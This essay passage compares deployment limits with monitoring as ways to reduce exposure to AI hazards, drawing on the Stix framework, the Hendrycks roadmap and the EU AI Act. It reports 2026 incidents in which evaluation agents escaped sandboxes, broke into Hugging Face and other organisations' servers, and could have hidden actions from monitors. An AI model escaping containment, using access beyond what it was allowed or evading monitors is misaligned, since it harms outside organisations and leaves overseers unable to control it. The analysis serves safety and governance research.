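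The list of high-stakes contexts rests on limited evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to analyse, of which two were about infrastructure and two about the military. The team added AI research because companies and researchers increasingly worry about it. All three choices are sensible, and governments already treat infrastructure as critical, but the scenarios are imagined, so they can't establish where failures are most likely.

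Stix and colleagues admit that a framework based on capabilities and propensities (what a system can do and what it tends to do) would be "intuitive and ideal". They prefer external limits for now because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on what those capabilities consist of. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI system would have to copy itself to pose this danger.

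Researchers also don't know how much of a capability is too much. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, whereas Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other. Capabilities could also be dangerous in combination even if each is below its own threshold.

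A company can cut off an email assistant's internet access without settling any of these questions. That is the framework's great advantage.

But the framework still requires some judgements of capability. The checklist includes questions about what undesirable behaviour a permission would allow "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system can manipulate its users. Some affordances also allow too many actions to consider each one. A reviewer could consider everything an agent might do with a calendar, but an agent that can run any code can do almost anything a computer can. For affordances like this, the practical choice is to refuse them or to confine the agent to an isolated machine.

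Capability tests also help in deciding when to impose limits. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber features because its tests and expert assessments suggested the model had become dangerous in that area. If OpenAI had ignored capabilities, it would have had to restrict every model equally or guess which ones needed limits. Stix and colleagues present their framework as a complement to work on capabilities, which is probably the best way to use it.

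They also acknowledge that limits make a system less useful, which gives people a reason to loosen them over time. The office worker in the example loses help with research and old emails, and a company loses more if it keeps agents out of its most valuable work.

### Whether organisations apply these limits

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some needed further changes first. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar process, but before deployment instead of after an incident.

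OpenAI says the stricter security has involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". That helps explain why companies don't adopt such limits earlier and makes OpenAI's decision to keep its training offline more impressive.

Evidence about other organisations is less complete. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions.

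These figures are probably rough, because Anthropic had its own model classify the actions and often couldn't see what safeguards its customers had in place. The figures also count actions, not organisations, so a few heavy users could strongly affect them.

Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. If that is about right, a rule requiring approval for irreversible steps would interrupt an agent roughly once in every 125 actions. Many organisations could adopt this limit with little disruption. It would interrupt work more often in jobs such as customer service, where much of the work is sending messages that can't be taken back.

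## Is limiting deployment the more direct way to reduce exposure?

A deployment limit reduces exposure more directly than monitoring does, if the limit holds. Exposure is what lies within an AI system's reach. A limit takes things out of reach beforehand, even if nobody detects a hazard, whereas monitoring does so only after somebody detects a hazard and responds in time. OpenAI uses a similar idea of exposure when it describes its security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

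Even when monitoring succeeds, the last step is usually to limit the agent, as when staff respond to an alarm by revoking its password or cutting its connection.

### Directness, effectiveness and cost

A measure is more direct if fewer things have to happen before exposure falls. That doesn't make it more effective or cheaper.

The agent that copies 100 customer files a minute can copy at most 1,000 if the company gives it access to only 1,000 of its 10,000 files. It also copies 1,000 if the company gives it access to all 10,000 and somebody stops it after ten minutes. The limit is more direct because it works even when nobody is there to stop the agent, but here the two measures are equally effective. Monitoring would do better if somebody stopped the agent after two minutes, when it had copied only 200 files. The limit may also sacrifice more useful work, because the agent can't work on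 the other 9,000 files.

Adding the slow monitor to the limit does not help the company in this case. The agent needs only ten minutes to copy its 1,000 files, so it finishes before anyone stops it.

The same comparison works for a month of actions. Suppose again that a company's agents attempt 10 hazardous actions in a month, and that its monitor and staff together let 2.8 of them through. The company could instead limit what the agents can do, for example by removing their access to its payment system. If a share *q* of the hazardous actions remains possible, 10 × *q* of them get through, which is fewer than with the monitor and staff whenever *q* is below 28%.

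| Arrangement | Hazardous actions that get through |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Limit that leaves 50% possible | 5 |
| Monitor | 2.8 |
| Limit that leaves 10% possible | 1 |
| Monitor, and limit that leaves 50% possible | 1.4 |
| Monitor, and limit that leaves 10% possible | 0.28 |

The weaker limit is just as direct as the stronger one, but it reduces exposure less than the monitor does. The last two rows come from multiplying the shares, for example 10 × 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.28. This is correct only if the limit and the monitor fail independently. If the monitor always misses the kind of action that the one getting past the stronger limit belongs to, adding the monitor doesn't reduce exposure any further.

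The staff time each approach takes depends mostly on harmless actions. The company's staff spend about 168 hours a month checking alarms, nearly all of them false. Suppose an employee needs one minute to do by hand each harmless action that the limit blocks. If the limit blocks 1% of the roughly one million harmless actions, doing them by hand takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. The limit takes less staff time than the monitor only if it blocks less than about 1% of harmless actions. A company can easily stay below that when it removes access its agents never use, but probably not when it takes a research assistant off the internet.

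### What people need to know before they set a limit

A deployment limit can work without anyone detecting a hazard while the system runs, but somebody has to decide in advance what to keep out of reach. People who deploy AI systems often have much less information for that decision than flood planners, who have maps of the areas likely to flood.

Zanotti and colleagues describe many AI systems as experimental technologies, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies whose risks and benefits are hard to estimate until people have some experience with them. Large language models are also general-purpose, so their users find applications that the developers didn't anticipate. Investigating an accident helps less than usual, because the next one may come from a different use. Zanotti and colleagues accept that people can't reduce a hazard they haven't specified, but think people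 can still identify areas of concern, such as medical diagnosis, and restrict use there.

How much a company has to know to set a limit depends on how it writes the limit. If it lists forbidden actions, it has to anticipate the dangers, whereas if it follows the principle of least privilege and grants only the access a task needs, it has to understand the task. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need medical records, and the company can see this without imagining every way the records could be abused. Least privilege works less well for a general assistant, because its users haven't decided in advance what they will ask it to do.

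Developers can also limit exposure when they know who might be harmed but not how. Zanotti and colleagues recommend prioritizing the protection of vulnerable groups, such as children and older people, when testing or introducing AI systems. They also count age restrictions on social networks as a way to reduce exposure, at least in principle. A company could therefore keep a new chatbot away from children at first, before working out how it might harm them.

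Some limits need detection while the system is running, as automated driving shows. Manufacturers design many automated cars to drive themselves only under set conditions, called the operational design domain. Suppose a car may drive itself only in one city, at up to 50 km/h and in dry weather. The speed limit is easy to enforce because the software can cap the car's speed. The car needs a map and its own position to stay within the city. It needs sensors to detect rain, and the weather rule has no effect until they do. If detection takes 20 seconds at 50 km/h, the car drives about 280 metres in conditions it wasn't designed for.

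If a self-driving car is restricted to certain weather, it needs a sensor to detect when conditions fall outside that limit. It also needs a safe fallback, such as pulling over or handing control to a driver who is paying attention, because the sensor is of little use if the car can only keep driving.

The case that limiting deployment is the more direct way to reduce exposure is strong for limits on what an AI can access, but much weaker for limits on what it can be used for, because these often depend on detecting the use. A company can lock an AI agent out of a folder with a permission check that works whatever the agent is trying to do. A ban on using a chatbot for medical diagnosis, however, works only if someone or something recognises diagnostic questions. If a filter recognises 90% of them, the other 10% get through, and people who phrase their questions unusually may get past it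 every time.

### When a limit fails unnoticed

The argument for limits depends on the limits holding, and in 2026 several did not. The most serious failure was at OpenAI, which was training and testing research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). In the tests involved, the sandboxes were supposed to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models' agents got out anyway. They broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to difficult cybersecurity tasks.

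Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the company's technical report and adds a June alert to the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent gets unintended internet access |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the evaluation needn't stop |
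| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, and agents get internet access again |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |

The isolation failed 55 days before OpenAI understood the consequences. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios reports that by the end, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into some of OpenAI's systems.

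Monitoring also failed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own claim about its August system, made when it already knew what the agents had done. Paging the team also doesn't guarantee a pause, as the alert on 27 June showed.

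OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This brings monitoring closer to a deployment limit, because responders stop the agent when they are unsure, but the agent can still act during those 30 minutes.

Limits on the agents' autonomy might have helped where the isolation failed. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents most responsible had also used unusually high reasoning effort. If OpenAI had removed the unsolved tasks or capped the effort, the agents would have had less reason or less time to look for answers elsewhere, and neither measure would have required anyone to detect anything. But the case for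 these limits is much easier to see in hindsight, and unsolved tasks are useful in an evaluation because they show when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't.

Reducing the hazard might have done more than either a limit or a monitor. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. For the company with 10 hazardous actions a month, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.1 a month, fewer than the stronger limit and the monitor together would let through.

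After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of these runs, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had internet access from the start because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the security firm Irregular.

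The earliest incidents happened in April, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began, and identified all three incidents by the next day.

Anthropic had run these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic trusted the isolation, so it left out the safeguards that, it says, would have blocked the behaviour. People make a similar mistake when they build behind a levee and give up other protection because they rely on it.

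Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He called the remedy "very straightforward" and said his firm had applied it within a day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, so four developers with separate safety teams relied on the same firm to isolate the tests properly.

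A fault that takes a day to fix but goes unnoticed for about three months is mainly a problem of detection, so deployment limits need monitoring of their own. This is often easier than monitoring an agent's behaviour. An engineer can test whether a supposedly sealed computer can reach the internet and get a yes or no answer, whereas a monitor watching an agent may have to find one hazardous action among 100,000 harmless ones.

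OpenAI now tests the isolation of its training systems on a large scale. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company uses its strongest models to attack the boundaries of these systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Testing the isolation this way is far better than assuming it holds, though a future model may find flaws that today's models missed.

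The cost of an unnoticed failure is easy to estimate for the company in the example. Its stronger limit lets through 1 hazardous action a month while it works and all 10 while it is broken. If it is broken for a share *f* of the time, the monthly average is

1 + 9 × *f*

If the limit is broken 20% of the time, the monthly average under it is 2.8, the same as with the monitor. If the limit failed for three months in a year, the average would be 3.25 a month, and the company would have done better with the monitor.

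The 2026 incidents also cast doubt on whether limits and monitors fail independently. OpenAI's agents could read secrets inside the company, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. An agent that can get out of a sandbox may well evade a monitor too, so the figure of 0.28 hazardous actions for the two together is optimistic.

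It still makes sense to use both monitoring and deployment limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI depends most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least certain how a model will behave, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as it widens access. Limits are especially valuable during training because developers don't need to predict what the model will do, as long as the limits can withstand it.

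### Lost benefits and displaced users

Restrictions meant to protect people from cyberattacks also hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the guardrails on AI providers' models couldn't distinguish someone responding to an intrusion from an intruder. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 logged events.

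The obvious remedy is to give vetted defenders access while keeping the limit for everyone else, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. This helps most if organisations get access before an attack, since they can't wait for someone to process an application during one.

Hugging Face's choice also illustrates a different objection, that users who run into a limit may move to a less restricted system. The calculation is the same as for a broken limit. If a fifth of the company's work moves to an equally hazardous agent with no limit or monitor, 2.8 hazardous actions a month get through, and the limit no longer has an advantage over the monitor, assuming the monitor drives nobody away. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its own soon, which would make switching easier.

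How serious displacement is depends on the hazard. A fraudster who moves to an unrestricted model is just as dangerous to the people he calls. But a company that keeps an agent out of its customer database protects those customers from that agent's mistakes, whatever other companies do, unless its own staff connect a different agent. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to limits on misuse and a weaker one to limits on what an operator connects to its own systems. Switching models even reduced Hugging Face's exposure in one respect, because it ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and so did not send the stolen credentials in its logs outside the company.

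Very strict limits can cost more than they are worth. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned whether physically separating AI data centres from the internet would add enough security to justify the expense. He told Fortune that companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world. OpenAI compromises by training models offline with stored web pages instead of live ones, which keeps part of the benefit of browsing.

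Isolation can also make tests less informative. Bloomberg reports that Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute have argued that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav runs a firm that sells such tests, but the institute has no similar interest. Their argument is reasonable, because a model may behave differently in an artificial network. A developer that isolates its tests completely might therefore miss a hazard, release the model, and expose far more people than the tests would have.

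These drawbacks matter when deciding how strict a limit should be, but they are not evidence that limiting deployment is a less direct way to reduce exposure.

### Risks that appear only at scale

A limited release can contain problems, but it can also hide them. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. If its developer starts with 1,000 users, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is harmed, so the trial will probably look like a success. A release to a million users would then harm about 100 people. A larger trial can partly solve this problem.

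Zanotti and colleagues raise the harder problem that some risks may not exist until a system is in extensive use. The Hugging Face incident is a small-scale example. OpenAI's agents passed on discoveries, divided the work and continued where others had stopped, which made them more capable together than any one was alone. A trial with a single agent couldn't have revealed this, however long it ran.

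In a small, controlled trial, designers can easily notice a problem and intervene, but they learn little about what would happen across a whole society. A larger trial is more realistic but puts more people at risk. Zanotti and colleagues see no easy solution and conclude that monitoring has to play a central role as use expands.

This is a good argument for continuing to monitor after a limited release, since a trial that reveals no problems doesn't prove that a wide release is safe. But it isn't an argument against the limit. If a developer plans to serve a million people and starts with 1,000, the other 999,000 aren't using the chatbot yet, whether or not the trial reveals anything.

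### Pressure to loosen limits

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into more important settings, with more resources and permissions. They warn that society could reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access for a single malfunction to cause a severe loss of control. People might deliberately create this state by connecting systems to critical work for short-term gains, and a system might contribute by exploiting weaknesses to expand its own access.

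In that state, Stix and colleagues argue, each change to a system or its setting is another "roll of the dice". If each change carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, for example, 50 changes would carry a chance of about 39%, though they don't claim to know the real figure. Their forecast is speculative, but the pressure they describe is familiar. Lahav named time pressure as one cause of the failures at Irregular.

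Monitoring is open to the same pressure and may decline even more easily, because nobody has to decide to weaken it. Staff can gradually stop reading alarms, whereas an agent usually gets a new permission only when somebody grants it. The loosening of a limit is therefore easier to record and challenge. This advantage is modest, though, because careless configuration can also remove a limit by accident.

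Stix and colleagues recommend limits to avoid or delay the state of vulnerability. If society reaches it anyway, they recommend several layers of defence, including constraints on what systems can affect and strict monitoring for unusual behaviour. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can give up a planned release, at least for some weeks and soon after a public failure. It is weaker evidence of what companies will do when the failure is less recent.

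### Does monitoring invite wider deployment?

Monitoring may have its own version of the levee effect, in which a company gives an AI system more users or more freedom once the system is monitored. If so, monitoring could increase exposure before an event while reducing exposure during one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, then paused that access after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured these actions, some of which were outside the model's sandbox. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and gave users better ways to inspect the model's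 work.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It also reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. These results are encouraging, but the model didn't necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour in each replay, and OpenAI was assessing its own work.

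Monitoring helped end a strict limit in this case. During the pause, the model could neither help the staff nor harm their systems, and restoring access made both possible again. But OpenAI restored only limited access, so its account doesn't show that the monitor led to wider deployment than before the pause. The account also doesn't show what the monitor contributed by itself, because OpenAI made three other changes at the same time. Without the monitor, OpenAI might have kept the model paused for longer, or it might have restored access anyway because of the other changes.

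When the new monitor pauses a session, the user can examine what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. A user who knows the task well may be the best judge of that, but he also wants the work finished, which gives him a reason to decide that the alarm was false.

The better a monitor is, the more extra deployment it takes to cancel its benefit. At the company in the example, 28% of hazardous actions still get through with the monitor in place. If managers feel reassured enough by the monitor to give the agents about 3.6 times as much work, 10 hazardous actions a month get through, as many as with no monitor and the original workload. If they increase the work tenfold, 28 a month get through.

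A limit that blocks a fixed share of hazardous actions can encourage expansion in the same way. Under the limit that leaves 10% of them possible, a tenfold increase in work would bring the company back to 10 hazardous actions a month. But if a developer caps the total, such as a model's users at 1,000 or an agent's spending at $100 a day, growing demand can't push it past the cap unless somebody changes the cap.

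Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep this training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't said what those improvements would look like. It decided to go offline partly because of the state of its monitoring systems, so better monitoring could well become a reason to reconnect. Reconnecting could be sensible, because models may learn things from the live internet that they can't learn from stored pages. But the models could then reach outside websites again, and the owners of those sites would depend on OpenAI's staff to respond to an alarm in time.

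## Why the research agenda left deployment limits to governance

Most deployment limits depend on decisions by a company or a government. OpenAI, for example, decided to take its training systems offline and will also decide when to reconnect them. This dependence may help explain why the 2021 roadmap for ML safety research by Hendrycks and colleagues covers limits so briefly, although it devotes one of its four parts to monitoring.

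### The agenda's stated scope

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "ML safety research" for ML research aimed at making society's use of ML more beneficial, especially by reducing long-term risks and rare but extreme ones. Deployment limits can fit this aim, since a hospital may benefit more from a language model if it uses the model only for letters. But the definition covers only ML research, so it leaves out laws, company policies and most of what a computer security department does.

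The roadmap doesn't cover deployment limits under systemic safety, even though its abstract summarises that part as "reducing deployment hazards". The two problems there are how to use ML to defend computers against attacks and how to use it to help leaders make better decisions. Solving them would make an AI system's surroundings safer, but it wouldn't restrict where anyone deploys the system.

In the same part, Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy and governance work will be "integral to safe deployment" and accept that technical solutions have limitations. They still keep to empirical ML research because they expect most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. Later they say that they strongly support research on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but leave these areas out to limit the paper's scope.

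The stated reason is therefore a division of labour. The roadmap doesn't argue that deployment limits work badly or that monitoring works better. It doesn't discuss deployment limits as a category, so saying that it left them to governance is partly an interpretation.

The research agenda also raises doubts about the institutions that would have to impose limits. It warns that economic incentives and regulation can't by themselves get competing developers to build safe models, because competition may push both companies and regulators to take shortcuts. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The agenda adds that strong safety rules usually come only after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can obstruct them.

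The roadmap's answer is to start safety research early. If researchers have already built a safety measure, companies can adopt it more cheaply, and regulators can set higher standards because they know companies can meet them. This is a good argument for research on monitoring, since a regulator can't sensibly require a reliable backdoor detector if nobody knows how to build one. It is less relevant to many deployment limits. A government needs no new technology to forbid an AI system to control nuclear weapons. It does need to be willing to impose the limit, and the roadmap's warnings about competition suggest that governments will often be unwilling.

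### What the agenda recommends after a detection

The agenda omits deployment limits even where they would be an obvious next step. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that large research groups scan their models for dangerous abilities, such as writing convincing falsehoods on any topic or running malicious code that a user supplies. They write that once a hazardous capability is identified, it "must be prevented or removed", and they propose training methods that stop a model from acquiring the capability or make the model forget it. Both remedies reduce the hazard. A developer could also reduce exposure by withholding the model or offering it only to vetted users, but they don't mention either option in this passage.

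Limiting access would be especially useful here because, according to the research agenda, it may be hard to tell whether training has removed a capability or only hidden it. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to write malware and thinks there is a 10% chance that the ability remains. If it releases the model to ten million people, the public's safety depends on the training having worked. A failure would do much less damage if only 100 vetted researchers had access while testing continued.

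Elsewhere, the roadmap assumes that developers have already restricted access to a system, and considers how researchers could help protect that restriction or take advantage of it. It notes that some ML systems may be private or "unsuitable for proliferation", and that these will need secure computers to run on. It also suggests that defending a model against attackers may be practical if its developer hasn't released it publicly and attackers can only send it a limited number of queries.

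The roadmap also proposes agents that act cautiously, obey constraints and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. These proposals work by changing how the agent behaves, although they resemble limits on autonomy. A limit such as requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action protects people even if the agent is reckless.

### Reasons the authors don't give

Several other explanations are plausible, though none is stated in the roadmap. They are inferences from the roadmap, from what Hendrycks wrote afterwards and from how ML research works.

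One reason is that deployment limits are hard to benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare methods by their scores. *Devising ML Metrics*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, states that metrics drive the ML field and that benchmarks are crucial for attracting researchers' attention. Anomaly detection is well suited to benchmarks. A team can publish a set of images, and anyone can then measure how many of the unfamiliar ones a detector flags and how often it raises a false alarm. No comparable test exists for a decision to release a model to 1,000 people instead of a million, because the result depends on who those people are and what they do with the model.

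*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on how systems, users and contexts interact, because the same capability that lets a model tutor chemistry students can also help somebody cause harm. A benchmark that tests only the model leaves out the users and the context, which most deployment limits are designed to change. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. If so, researchers could improve detection scores every year without learning where it is safe to deploy a model.

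A later post by Hendrycks and a co-author, in the series Pragmatic AI Safety, gives this explanation some support. They restrict their list of research areas to problems that are suited to empirical ML research and that people can work on without making AI more capable in general. Most release decisions would fail the first condition but not the second, since restricting who can use a model doesn't make it more capable.

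Another possible reason is that limits cost developers revenue. A developer that restricts a model to 1,000 users loses the revenue from everyone else, whereas one that monitors the model can keep those customers. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, said that keeping a human in the loop would become very hard and very expensive. He also described safety as a common good that companies don't have enough incentive to invest in. Researchers who want companies to adopt their work may therefore prefer to study monitoring.

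But the Pragmatic AI Safety post is evidence against this explanation. Its first research area is power-averseness, giving models incentives not to gain more power than they need. Hendrycks and his co-author list the objection that this could make models less valuable commercially, and especially in war, and they ask what organisation would want to limit its own power. They still give the area their highest rating for importance and neglectedness. If the cost to developers had been enough to exclude a topic, they would probably have excluded this one.

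Researchers also rarely have the authority to impose a limit. A doctoral student can build a better detector and publish it, but she can't decide how many customers get a company's model or whether a hospital uses it for diagnosis. *Engineering a Safer World*, a post on modelling the risk of losing control of AI, quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who requires only that responsibility for safety be distributed appropriately across the whole sociotechnical system, meaning people and organisations as well as technology. On this view, researchers can reasonably build tools while executives and regulators control access. The arrangement fails if executives and regulators don't do their part, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues feared.

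Deployment limits may also have looked like a solved problem in 2021, and the roadmap covers unsolved ones. System administrators had been restricting accounts and disconnecting sensitive computers for decades, and few AI systems at the time could do much through other software. The roadmap mentioned that neural networks were learning to write code and interact with the outside world, but cited this as a reason for more research on cyber defence.

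Finally, the agenda may have left deployment limits to governance because monitoring seemed to cover avoidance already. In the later post, Hendrycks and his co-author take monitoring "to mean avoiding exposure to hazards as much as possible", for example by detecting problems before they grow worse. Taken literally, this would include keeping an AI system away from anything it could damage. But as in Hendrycks's textbook, the research areas listed under monitoring only help people find or understand problems. Someone who started from the broad definition could easily overlook that these areas don't include deployment limits.

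The same post lists the criticism that anomaly detection is sometimes only a protective measure, and that preventative measures are preferable for other high-risk technologies. This is close to the disaster planner's view. Hendrycks and his co-author were evidently aware of this criticism, though they say they don't necessarily agree with the ones they list.

The best-supported explanation is that the authors chose problems suited to ML researchers, which is close to what they say themselves. The later post confirms that they tailored the roadmap to academics in at least one respect, leaving out a full discussion of existential risk because much of that audience wouldn't have been receptive. The lack of authority to impose limits fits this explanation too. Lost revenue is the weakest explanation, given how highly Hendrycks and his co-author rated power-averseness.

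### Permissions and isolation as research problems

The 2022 paper weakens the claim that the agenda left limits entirely to governance. Besides least privilege, Hendrycks and Mazeika list separation of duties, so that no single agent can control or misuse a system alone, and loose coupling, which means connecting components so that a failure in one is less likely to spread quickly to the rest.

Suppose a shop uses one AI system to forecast demand and another to order stock. If the second system places orders within seconds, a forecast with an extra zero could lead the shop to buy 10,000 umbrellas instead of 1,000 before anyone sees the mistake. If the shop holds every order for an hour, its staff have time to cancel. The forecasts are no more accurate, but a bad one doesn't immediately become a purchase. The delay also makes monitoring more useful, because an alarm can arrive before the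 order goes out.

However, Hendrycks and Mazeika present these principles as features that safety-critical systems share. They don't treat the principles as a research area alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment, or connect them to systemic safety, the other area they credit with reducing exposure.

Designing permissions and isolating AI systems are technical research problems, so leaving them out of a technical agenda was largely a mistake. When OpenAI had its models attack the boundaries of its own training systems, the models found flaws that the company hadn't known about, so isolation was still an unsolved problem for a leading developer in 2026. A law can require a company to isolate its agents, but someone still has to work out how to build a boundary that a capable agent can't cross.

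Hendrycks and his co-author even describe some research of this kind, reporting that they were developing power penalties and power limits. They also suggest that before an agent starts a task, other models could predict which types of power it will need and how much. A company could use these predictions to set the agent's permissions, which would partly automate least privilege. The post places this work under alignment, which it defines as reducing hazards inherent in models. That label fits training a model not to seek power, but a permission that the model can't exceed reduces exposure instead.

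Researchers can benchmark permission design too. Suppose they collect 100 office tasks and record which of 50 permissions each one needs. The average task needs three. They then compare three ways of granting permissions. The following results are hypothetical.

| Method | Unneeded permissions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant all 50 permissions | 47 | 100 |
| Grant the same ten for every task | 8 | 60 |
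| Have a model predict what each task needs | 1 | 92 |

Other researchers could try to complete more than 92 tasks without granting any more unneeded permissions. The difficulty of benchmarking is therefore a good explanation for why the agenda omits release decisions, but a poor one for why it omits permission design. The focus on ML readers doesn't fully explain why it omits permission design either, because although isolation belongs mostly to computer security, predicting which permissions a task needs is an ordinary ML problem.

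A good score on this benchmark wouldn't show whether a company should let an agent run its payroll. That depends on how much the company values the time it would save and on who would suffer from a mistake. Researchers can inform this decision, but the people who make it must also be accountable to the employees who might not get paid.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both deployment limits and monitoring. It bans some uses of AI. For example, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. An employer that obeys the law doesn't expose its staff to an emotion-reading system, even one that could be monitored well.

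The Act permits a longer list of "high-risk" uses but attaches duties to them. These uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure, and a separate category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The high-risk classification doesn't cap how many people a use can affect, so a company may still use AI to screen a million job applications if it and its supplier meet the requirements.

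Human oversight is one of these requirements. The supplier has to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limitations, override its output and stop it, and the organisation using the system has to assign competent people to do this. This makes it possible to limit the system's autonomy, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. If a recruiter accepts every ranking the system produces, applicants are as exposed to its errors as they would be without the recruiter.

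The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, which limits the system's autonomy.

Post-market monitoring is a separate duty, which requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The duty to act on problems comes from other parts of the Act. A supplier with reason to believe its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and an organisation with reason to consider its system dangerous must suspend its use. The Act therefore spells out the step between detecting a hazard and reducing exposure to it, which the ML safety mapping leaves out.

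Under these rules, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed both and added new bans, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Effect on use | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Rules the use out | 2 February 2025 |
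| New bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Rules the use out | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Allows the use if a person can override or stop the system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Post-market monitoring of high-risk systems | Allows the use and requires the supplier to watch it | The same dates |

European legislators added to the outright bans while delaying the oversight and monitoring requirements by 12 to 16 months. When the European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, it pointed out that the technical standards that companies would need weren't ready. This supports the roadmap's argument that regulators can demand more when technical solutions already exist. The bans didn't have to wait for standards, because a company can comply by not using the system.

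The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, although Stix and colleagues consider the military one of the contexts where a malfunction could do the most harm.

### Company safety frameworks

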